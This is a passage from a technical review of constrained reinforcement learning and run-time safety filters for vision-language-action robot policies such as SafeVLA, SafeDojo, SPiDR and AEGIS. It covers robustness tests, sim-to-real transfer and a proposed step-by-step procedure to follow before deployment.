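
Tayal and Nambi found the same pattern when they tested SafeVLA as a baseline for ShieldVLA, with costs close to the original ones in both navigation and fetching. The match is surprising because they describe using a few fixed colours instead of random ones, and they left the materials unchanged. The two sets of tests may have been more alike than described.

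Zhang and colleagues also tried two cruder changes in navigation, and the cost was over the limit in both cases. Flipping the images raised the cost to 3.540 and lowered success to 0.628. Adding Gaussian noise, a small random error in each pixel, raised the cost to 2.640 and left success at 0.820.

### ShieldVLA's visual tests and their explanation

ShieldVLA was more robust to the same kinds of change. The table lists mean cumulative costs for both methods over 200 episodes for each colour or lighting variant.

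| Condition | TurtleBot-Nav: SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Navigation: SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Fetching: SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.6 | 6.9 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Colour | 22.6 | 7.8 | 3.42 | 1.17 | 15.1 | 6.20 |
| Lighting | 22.7 | 5.7 | 2.33 | 0.91 | 8.33 | 6.33 |
| Both | 22.7 | 10.7 | 3.27 | 0.77 | 12.66 | 7.18 |

In the two Safety-CHORES tasks, ShieldVLA stayed within the cost limits (2.32 for navigation and 8.67 for fetching) in all six changed conditions, while SafeVLA did so in one. Part of this advantage comes from ShieldVLA's lower fetching cost before any change. It was 5.50, which left room for an increase, whereas SafeVLA's was already slightly over the limit.

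Tayal and Nambi attribute the result to the safety critic, the network that estimates whether the robot can still stay safe. They argue that when the images look unfamiliar, the critic's estimates become more conservative and the gate switches to safety earlier, which steers the policy towards recovery. They contrast this with SafeVLA's multiplier, which can't change at test time.

This explanation can't be right as it stands, because neither the critic nor the gate operates at test time. According to the paper, the trained policy runs alone, with frozen parameters and no run-time shield, so a conservative value from the critic would not affect the robot's actions. The objection to SafeVLA's multiplier applies equally to ShieldVLA's gate. There is also no general reason for a network to become more cautious when its input looks strange, and the paper gives no critic values for the altered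 images.

A more plausible explanation is that, because of the gate, the policy learned during training to stay farther from obstacles. A small error under unusual lighting would then be less likely to end in contact. Measuring how close each policy comes to obstacles in normal conditions would test this.

Greater clearance wouldn't explain why ShieldVLA's navigation cost fell by almost half with new colours and lighting, while its success rate rose from 0.68 to 0.70. Unfamiliar images shouldn't make a policy both safer and more successful. The cost had a standard deviation of 0.23 across training runs, so some of the drop could reflect which trained policy was tested.

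The paper also defines the combined condition in two ways. The main text describes applying colour and lighting changes together, while an appendix describes averaging the results of the five separate variants. The TurtleBot-Nav cost of 10.7 can't be that average, because it is higher than the results for colour (7.8) and lighting (5.7). The success rate in the appendix, 0.54, does equal the average of the variants, but the main table gives 0.51. The joint definition is probably the right one for the costs, but the success rate is uncertain.

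### Changed instructions

Zhang and colleagues reworded the navigation instructions in four ways. SafeVLA's costs don't depend on the instruction, but the robot's route does, and a robot that misunderstands its task may wander through more rooms.

| Instruction | Success rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.865 | 1.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.749 | 2.510 |
| New sentence structure | 0.829 | 3.960 |
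| Garbled text | 0.296 | 2.547 |
| Changed order | 0.195 | 1.285 |

The SafeVLA paper concludes that the cost remains low and that the policy does not become unsafe when confusing instructions lower its success. The cost does stay far below FLaRe's usual 12.356, but only the changed order keeps it within the limit of 2.32, and with that change the robot fails four tasks in five.

The new sentence structure raised cost the most, more than doubling it, although success hardly fell. The increase totals about 421 over 200 episodes, so one long jam could account for most of it. Without the costs of individual episodes, it is hard to know whether the wording was responsible.

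Among the changes in this group, the paper gives results for the other policies only for synonyms, and these results make a much stronger case for constrained training. With synonyms, FLaRe's cost rose from 12.356 to 41.475, and its success fell from 0.822 to 0.570. SafeVLA's cost rose by 0.656. The cost of the imitation-trained policy that both started from fell slightly, from 13.503 to 11.398. Reward-only training therefore seems to have made the robot's safety more sensitive to wording, and constrained training prevented most of this.

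The cost with reordered instructions may be low only because the policy stops before finishing the task, as happened with Nguyen and colleagues' cautious selection rule. Reporting episode length or cost per step would distinguish careful driving from early stopping.

### Unfamiliar places and impossible tasks

DivScene is a dataset with 81 types of scene, including shops, workplaces and public buildings. Zhang and colleagues tested the policies there without further training. SafeVLA's average cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe and 14.4 for the imitation-trained policy. Its success rate was 0.39, close to FLaRe's 0.37. The two policies had identical success rates in three of the six groups of scenes, so SafeVLA didn't achieve its lower cost by completing fewer tasks.

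The DivScene test is the best evidence that the learned behaviour carries over to new places. It is weaker evidence about harder places, because SafeVLA's cost there was lower than the 1.854 it had in ordinary test houses, even though it succeeded less than half as often. SafeVLA and FLaRe both had their lowest costs, 0.4 and 3.5, in the group labelled safety-critical, which includes hospitals and kitchens, and their highest, 2.3 and 15.1, in stores. The label evidently describes what the places are used for rather than how often these robots break a rule in them.

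In another test, Zhang and colleagues combined new goals with unfamiliar instructions so that almost every attempt failed. SafeVLA's mean cost was 2.20, just under the navigation limit. The imitation-trained policy's was 14.63, and FLaRe's was 71.68, almost six times its usual navigation cost. If all of FLaRe's episodes ran to the 600-step cap, it broke a rule about once every eight steps.

The difference makes sense given how the policies were trained. FLaRe was not penalized for hitting things while searching, so even a tiny chance of success was worth another few hundred steps. Under a cost limit, every further step risks adding cost, so ending a hopeless search becomes the better choice. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA explores cautiously for a while and often stops moving if it finds no way to do the task.

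The SafeVLA paper presents the result as strong support for its claim that safety is separate from task success. The result does show that SafeVLA fails far less destructively than FLaRe. But much of the benefit may come from stopping at the right time, which is useful but different from moving safely through a confusing room. Stopping also carries no risk in the simulator, because the episode ends and the robot disappears from the scene. In a real home, the robot would stay where it stopped, which might be in front of a door.

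### New safety rules

To test whether the policy had learned something broader than its five rules, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to analyse unsafe behaviour in recorded episodes. They chose five new predicates from the results and counted how often each policy violated them. The last column gives the share of these violations that the original five rules had also detected.

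| New rule | FLaRe, mean cost | SafeVLA, mean cost | Already covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive spinning or rocking | 5.362 | 0.240 | 95.29% |
| Getting stuck at a door | 1.548 | 0.065 | 99.21% |
| Making an object fall | 0.679 | 0.185 | 96.66% |
| Misusing electrical appliances | 0.351 | 0.015 | 99.50% |
| Hitting a wall | 0.210 | 0.025 | 100% |
| Sum | 8.150 | 0.530 | |

The paper lists FLaRe's total cost as 11.140, but FLaRe's five costs add up to 8.150. With the corrected total, SafeVLA's cost is 93% lower than FLaRe's instead of 95%, so the error makes little difference.

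The high coverage in the last column undermines the claim that the policy generalises to rules it never trained on, although Zhang and colleagues reasonably use it to show that their original rules were representative. If the original rules catch at least 95% of the violations of a new rule, training has already penalised almost all of them under the original rules. The cost of the new rule can then be at most the original cost divided by 0.95. For SafeVLA, with an original cost of 1.920 in this test, that limit is about 2.0 even if the policy has learned nothing beyond its five rules.

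A better test would count only the violations that the original rules miss, or use new rules that overlap little with the original ones, such as a rule against carrying a knife with the blade pointing outwards. SafeVLA's smallest percentage improvement over FLaRe, 73%, was in avoiding making objects fall. This fits the earlier finding that SafeVLA's gains come mostly from better driving.

### Physics, people and sensor faults

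None of these tests changes the physics, although that is the shift the worst-case bound describes. Studies of simpler robots suggest this omission matters. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) named the problem "constrained model misspecification" and studied it on six simulated control tasks with altered dynamics. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) warn that a policy that satisfies its constraints in training can easily violate them in deployment.

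In recent experiments, As and colleagues trained policies under a cost limit in one version of a simulator and tested them in another, on six tasks that included walking robots and a race car. Policies from ordinary constrained training exceeded the limit on all six tasks, as did policies trained with domain randomisation, a common precaution in which training covers many randomly varied versions of the physics.

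Domain randomisation can fail because the safety limit applies to the average cost across training conditions. Suppose training covers ten floors with different friction, and the robot has a cost of 1 on nine of them and 11 on the slipperiest. Its average cost is 2, which meets a limit of 2, but if the customer has the slippery floor, the cost is 11 every time. The real physics may also lie outside the range that the designer chose to vary.

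Sun and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold for every version of the physics in a chosen set $\mathcal{U}$. Written for costs, the requirement is

$$\max_{P' \in \mathcal{U}} J_c^{P'}(\pi) \le b.$$

A buyer would want this from a cost limit, but it is harder to train for. The physics that produce the highest cost may differ from those that produce the lowest reward, and both can change whenever the policy changes. Sun and colleagues note that strong duality may fail in this setting, so the usual theoretical argument for finding the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier no longer applies.

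A basic physics test in Safety-CHORES would take little work. The simulator could move the base 18 or 22 cm when the policy commands 20 cm, delay some actions by a step, or make the gripper drop a fraction of the objects it picks up. Comparing SafeVLA and FLaRe under the same changes would show whether SafeVLA still has the lower safety cost. Zhang and colleagues list physical interaction dynamics among the challenges for future work.

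Moving people are a larger difference from training. In the training houses, objects generally stay where they are unless the robot disturbs them, so a policy can avoid a chair outside its view by remembering where it was. Relying on memory could be dangerous around a toddler, who may have moved since the last image. Adding people would change the transition probabilities as well as the scenes, because people react to the robot. It would also require new cost functions, since none of SafeVLA's five rules mentions a person.

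Of the tests, Gaussian noise comes closest to a sensor fault, and it is a mild one. It blurs every image slightly but leaves the scene recognisable. A frozen camera is more misleading because it delivers a sharp image of a place the robot has already left. The policy might detect from its 100-step history that the image has stopped changing, but training would not have rewarded this if the cameras always worked. Other untested faults include the loss of one of the two cameras, a camera knocked a few degrees out of position, and delayed images.

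A real home is also likely to differ from the simulator in several ways at once. A robot might cope with strange lighting if it has room to correct its course, and with slipping wheels if it can see clearly, but the two together could cause a collision.

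## Preparing the policy for a physical robot

Hardware trials are the most direct way to check whether a cost limit still holds under these combined shifts. Few trials have been published, they are small, and some were reported without counts.

### Trials on robot arms

Zhang and colleagues put one constrained policy, for the pick-up task, on a platform with two Realman arms, robotic hands and a camera that looks out from the robot's own viewpoint. They took four measures to narrow the gap between simulator and robot:

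- A pose estimator, FoundationPose, turned the camera images into positions and orientations of objects.
- The policy chose high-level actions or hand movements, and a separate controller turned these into motor commands.
- They tuned the simulator's controller settings and timing until its motion matched the real arms.
- They used the same software in simulation and on the robot to estimate poses and calculate joint angles.

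The SafeVLA paper reports that the robot avoided obstacles much as it did in simulation, and concludes that safety constraints learned in simulation transfer effectively. But it doesn't give the number of trials, successes or violations, or any result for an unconstrained policy on the same arms. The set-up also makes the test easier. If the policy receives object poses instead of raw images, the pose estimator mostly has to handle changes in lighting and colour. The pick-up task also starts with the robot in front of a surface, so it barely tests the driving that produced most of SafeVLA's measured gains in navigation.

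*SafeDojo* does give counts. Its five tasks for Franka arms were moving a bowl to a plate, picking out an apple, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks with one arm, and stacking blocks with two arms. A box stood in the arm's path each time. Each method had ten trials per task, so the table shows results out of 50.

| Method | Completed | Completed without touching the box | Share of completions without contact |
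|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, imitation only | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| AEGIS | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| PPO | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 | 33% |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 | 92% |

The last column is stronger evidence for constrained training than anything in the SafeVLA paper. The three methods trained for reward alone (PPO, WMPO and WoVR) touched the box in about two thirds of their completed trials, compared with about a tenth for the two constrained methods. The constrained methods achieved this even though every collision in the training data came from simulation. The robot data used to adapt the policies consisted of 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

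The table leaves out contacts during failed trials, and SafeVLA failed 30 of its 50 trials, so its overall collision rate could be much higher than it appears from the last column. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the rate of safe success is 56% to 81% for SafeDojo and 24% to 50% for SafeVLA. The gap is probably real on these tasks, but tests with a box on a table may not predict how either policy would perform in a cluttered kitchen.

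### Limits that held on legged robots

Legged robots are easier to check because sensors in their joints record some violations directly. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) trained walking policies with three reward terms and 11 constraints. Six of the constraints limit how often something undesirable happens. For example, at most 2.5% of joint readings may fall outside the permitted range of angles. The other five limit an average, such as how fast a foot slides while it touches the ground.

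In simulation, the method produced policies for seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kg. The researchers then ran policies on two real quadrupeds, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, and recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo on outdoor routes.

| Constraint | Limit | Raibo in simulation | Raibo outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint velocity | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
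| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The robot stayed well within all three limits. The researchers checked only these three on hardware because the robot's sensors can measure them directly, so there are no outdoor figures for body contact, foot slip or the other constraints.

The training method helps explain the room to spare. Instead of a Lagrange multiplier, it uses a logarithmic barrier:

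$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{c_k}(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm drops steeply as a cost approaches its limit $d_k$, so training pushes the policy to stop short of the limit, which a Lagrangian method doesn't do. With the standard setting of $t = 100$, the joint-angle cost settled at 0.015. With $t = 10$ it settled at 0.004. With $t = 1000$ it settled at 0.023, but the cost for unwanted body motion ended at 0.45, over its limit of 0.35. With P3O, a penalty method, the joint-angle cost finished at exactly 0.025.

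The constrained training produced a "teacher" policy that used information available only in simulation, such as ground friction. The real robot instead ran a second network that had learned to copy the teacher's actions from the history of sensor readings, and the three limits still held.

*CaT* (2024), or "Constraints as Terminations", uses a simpler method. When the robot breaks a constraint during training, the episode may end at random, and the robot loses the reward it could still have earned. This bounds the probability of a violation and needs few changes to ordinary PPO. With this method, the quadruped Solo-12 learned to cross difficult terrain. This shows that the constraints left room for agile movement, but it doesn't measure how often the robot broke them.

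### Training for uncertain physics

Raibo's training included domain randomisation, in which the researchers varied sensor noise, motor friction, controller gains, the position and shape of the feet, ground friction and control delay.

Sun and colleagues use a robust CMDP, which applies the limit to every version of the physics in a chosen set instead of to their average. But if the set is wide enough to include a floor so slippery that the robot can barely stop, the policy has to meet the limit there too. A policy that can't tell floors apart will then move slowly on all of them. According to As and colleagues, the robust methods with formal guarantees are also hard to scale and usually require large changes to existing training software.

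Their own method, SPiDR, keeps domain randomisation and changes only the cost. At each training step, it asks $n$ differently configured simulators to predict the next state from the same state and action. The more the predictions differ, the higher the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is simulator $i$'s prediction for component $j$ of the next state, such as the robot's position along one axis. The weight $\lambda$ is a fixed setting, not the Lagrange multiplier.

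Suppose the command is to drive 20 cm. On bare floor, four simulators predict movements of 19, 20, 20 and 21 cm, with a variance of 0.5. On a thick rug, they predict 14, 18, 22 and 26 cm, with a variance of 20. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, each step adds 0.005 to the cost on the floor and 0.2 on the rug. Crossing the rug in 12 steps would add 2.4, slightly more than SafeVLA's entire cost limit for navigation, even if the robot touched nothing. Going around it in 30 steps would add 0.15. The policy learns to avoid places where the simulators' predictions differ widely, and it can move normally elsewhere.

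As and colleagues tested this on two robots, running five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1 quadruped. SPiDR's policies met the cost limit on both robots. Policies from ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real robots. The paper plots these costs but doesn't give the figures in its text. On the Go1, SPiDR completed all its trials without falling. RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials with its default settings and fell in the rest. On the car, caution also improved task performance, because the policies from ordinary randomisation tended to overshoot the target.

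In three simulated tasks, the method kept the cost within the limit with eight or more simulators, and using up to 32 added little training time. It also worked on a small task in which the policy received only 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images, while the penalty used the simulator's true state. SafeVLA also computes its costs from the true state, so the penalty could in principle be used there. But predicting the next state of a pole on a cart is much easier than predicting that of a furnished house.

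SPiDR's guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the real gap between simulator and robot. Nobody can measure that gap without the robot, so SPiDR uses the differences among simulators' predictions instead. If every simulator leaves out the raised edge of the rug, their predictions will be similar, and the penalty will be close to zero even though the robot will get stuck there.

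Domain randomisation failed on the Go1, whereas Raibo stayed within its limits. The studies used different constraints, so their results can't be compared directly. But Raibo's costs were already well under the limits in simulation, and its network could infer something about the ground from its sensor history. Either could have kept Raibo within its limits despite a difference between simulation and reality like the one that pushed the Go1 over its limit.

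### A margin in numbers

A designer can also keep the simulator unchanged and train to a tighter limit. For example, if SafeVLA's navigation limit of 2.32 has to hold in a real home, the designer would train the policy to a limit below 2.32.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing the colours, lighting and materials together raised the cost by 1.358. If the home causes the same increase, the cost in normal simulation can be at most

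$$2.32 - 1.358 \approx 0.96.$$

That is the true mean, which a test only estimates. If the cost has a standard deviation of 3 between episodes, the standard error over 200 test episodes is $3/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.21$. A one-sided 95% bound adds 1.645 times that, or 0.35, so the measured mean must be no higher than about 0.61.

This limit is about 5% of FLaRe's cost, half the strictest limit that Zhang and colleagues tried, so we don't know how much performance the margin would sacrifice. The calculation is also optimistic, because it allows for changed images but not for slipping wheels or faulty sensors. A tighter limit also makes the policy more careful everywhere, including in places that the simulator models well. SPiDR adds the margin where the simulators' predictions differ, which should sacrifice less performance if those are the places they model poorly.

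### Correcting actions at run time

The usual mathematical tool for a run-time filter is a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's situation $x$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the gap between gripper and obstacle. The filter solves

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

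where $u_{\text{VLA}}$ is the action the policy proposes and $\dot h$ is how fast the gap is changing. The gap may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to its size.

Suppose a gripper moves towards a glass at 0.4 m/s and sideways at 0.1 m/s, with $\alpha = 10$. At a distance of 10 cm, the filter allows an approach speed of up to 1 m/s, so it changes nothing. At 1 cm, it allows only 0.1 m/s, so it cuts the approach speed to that value and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. With 20 control steps per second, the gripper covers half of the remaining gap at each step and never reaches the glass.

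The filter works only if the robot locates the glass accurately. If the camera places the glass 2 cm too far away, the filter calculates a gap of 3 cm when the true gap is 1 cm. It then allows a speed of 0.3 m/s, and the gripper hits the glass within one step.

AEGIS, the filter from *VLSA*, keeps an ellipsoid around the gripper apart from another around the most critical obstacle. A vision-language model identifies that obstacle from the instruction and the scene. An object detector then finds it in the image, depth cameras capture it as a cloud of 3D points, and the software fits an ellipsoid around the points. Solving for the safe action takes 0.356 milliseconds per step.

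Besides avoiding more collisions on SafeLIBERO, AEGIS raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5% with the full range of movements. An arm that doesn't knock things over is less likely to block its own path. Success fell only on the suite of long tasks, from 54.3% to 46.3%. It also fell in *SafeDojo*'s simulated tests, where AEGIS filtered a different policy, OpenVLA-OFT. A likely reason for such losses, according to *VLSA*, is that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, and the policy fails to recover from them. A good result with one policy is therefore weak evidence that AEGIS will work well with another.

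*VLSA* proves that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. But the clean-up step discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can cut off a handle or a spout. The remaining collisions came mainly from discarding points this way, naming the wrong obstacle and locating it badly. Other parts of the arm also hit things, because the safety filter protects only the gripper. *VLSA* also tests AEGIS on two tasks with a real Franka arm, but shows the comparison on video instead of reporting trial counts.

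AEGIS identifies the obstacle once, at the start of an episode, so its information is out of date if someone then moves the obstacle. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a source of information inside the VLA that requires less computation. A few of the VLA's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the network draws on, consistently focus on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads one such head at every step, takes the object with the most attention as the target, and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most attention, it treats the whole scene as obstacles. If no safe action exists, it stops the arm.

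Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. They compared KNOWS with a "naive" filter that is given the obstacle's exact initial position but never updates it. The table shows their results averaged over the four task suites. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, then the percentage with a safe success.

| Filter | Level I, near the target | Level II, in the path | Level III, moving |
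|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 / 11.5 | 77.0 / 20.0 | 76.3 / 21.4 |
| Naive | 17.8 / 63.1 | 23.9 / 55.6 | 70.8 / 25.5 |
| KNOWS | 23.6 / 59.9 | 31.3 / 53.8 | 26.9 / 55.8 |

With a moving obstacle, the naive filter is hardly better than no filter, while KNOWS does about as well as it does with static obstacles. With KNOWS, the robot still collides in roughly a quarter of episodes, and KNOWS also protects only the gripper. The whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards, so the smaller computer on board a robot could easily miss the deadline. Stopping is also an imperfect fallback, because a moving object can still hit a stationary arm.

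### Trained constraints and filters together

*VLSA* and Park and colleagues both describe safety in reinforcement learning as a soft objective and object to the resources retraining requires. They are right that retraining takes a lot of resources and that nothing in SafeVLA blocks a dangerous action once the network has picked it.

But a filter guarantees its constraint only for the geometry it receives. Even in its better setting, AEGIS had a collision in 22% of episodes. *SafeDojo* objects that filters need precise geometry and camera calibration, which matches the causes *VLSA* lists for these collisions. Filters also take work to set up, since AEGIS needs calibrated depth cameras and KNOWS needs a segmentation model fine-tuned on the objects in the scene. And a filter that guards the gripper won't prevent a wheeled base from getting stuck in a corner, or a knife from falling when the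 robot bumps the table.

*SafeDojo*'s hardware trials compare the AEGIS filter with SafeVLA but don't combine them, since AEGIS ran only on the imitation-trained policy. AEGIS raised that policy's safe successes from 5 to 8 out of 50, while SafeVLA reached 18 without a filter. *SafeDojo* does recommend adding run-time monitoring and human oversight to its own policies.

The simulated results give a rough estimate of how well SafeVLA would work with the AEGIS filter. On Level I, AEGIS roughly halved the share of episodes with a collision, from 36.1% to 18.5%. A similar reduction would lower SafeVLA's rate from 28.7% to about 15%. The actual rate could be lower, since a constrained policy should need fewer corrections and so spend less time in unfamiliar positions. It could also be higher, because the policy and the filter rely on cameras in the same room, and a glass vase that one misses may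 also be hard for the other to detect. A proper test would run the constrained and unconstrained policies with and without the filter, and count how often the filter intervenes.

### A procedure before deployment

None of the studies validates a complete procedure. The steps below start with the checks that need the fewest resources, and some steps have stronger evidence than others.

1. List the hazards of the actual site and decide what guards against each one: a cost with its own limit, a filter, or a physical measure such as a barrier or a weaker motor. SafeVLA's five rules never mention people, and its summed limit allowed contact with dangerous equipment to go up. If a hazard could injure someone and nothing on the list covers it, the robot shouldn't run there.

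2. Compare the simulator with the robot. Send both the same commands in an empty room, then tune the simulator, as Zhang and colleagues did for their arms. They don't report how much this helped, but As and colleagues' trials show how badly a policy can break its limit when the gap remains. Motion outside the range of physics used in training means that the range is wrong, and the policy needs retraining.

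3. Train with a margin, and test the policy separately under each plausible version of the physics and images. The evidence here is fairly good: SPiDR's penalty held on two robots where ordinary randomisation failed, and Raibo's barrier method left room that carried over outdoors. The upper confidence bound on cost should be under the limit in the worst version, not just on average. A policy that meets the limit only by giving up the task isn't ready either.

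4. Run the complete software in simulation, with the filter, the real camera resolution and the computer that the robot will carry. Freeze a camera, delay the images, and shift the obstacle's estimated position by 2 cm. The perception failures in *VLSA* and the naive filter's results with moving obstacles are good reasons for this step. Deployment should wait if the filter misses its deadline, or if any of these faults leads to a collision that a stop would have prevented.

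5. Move to the physical robot at low speed, with foam or cardboard in place of fragile objects and nobody within reach. Count every contact, including those in failed trials, and run the unconstrained policy for comparison. *SafeDojo*'s box trials are a reasonable model, but ten trials per task are too few. Ten without a contact are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a contact rate of 26%, and it takes about 300 to get that figure down to 1%. One contact that would have hurt a person is enough to stop, whatever the average.

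6. Start real use under supervision, and keep recording what the robot's own sensors can measure, such as joint torque, unexpected contact and the number of times the filter corrects an action. Raibo's outdoor data show that such monitoring is practical for some constraints, though 25 minutes is a short record. If corrections become more frequent than they were in the trials, the home probably differs from the test conditions in some way that matters, and the robot should stop until someone finds out why. A new gripper, camera or policy checkpoint sends the procedure back to step 2.
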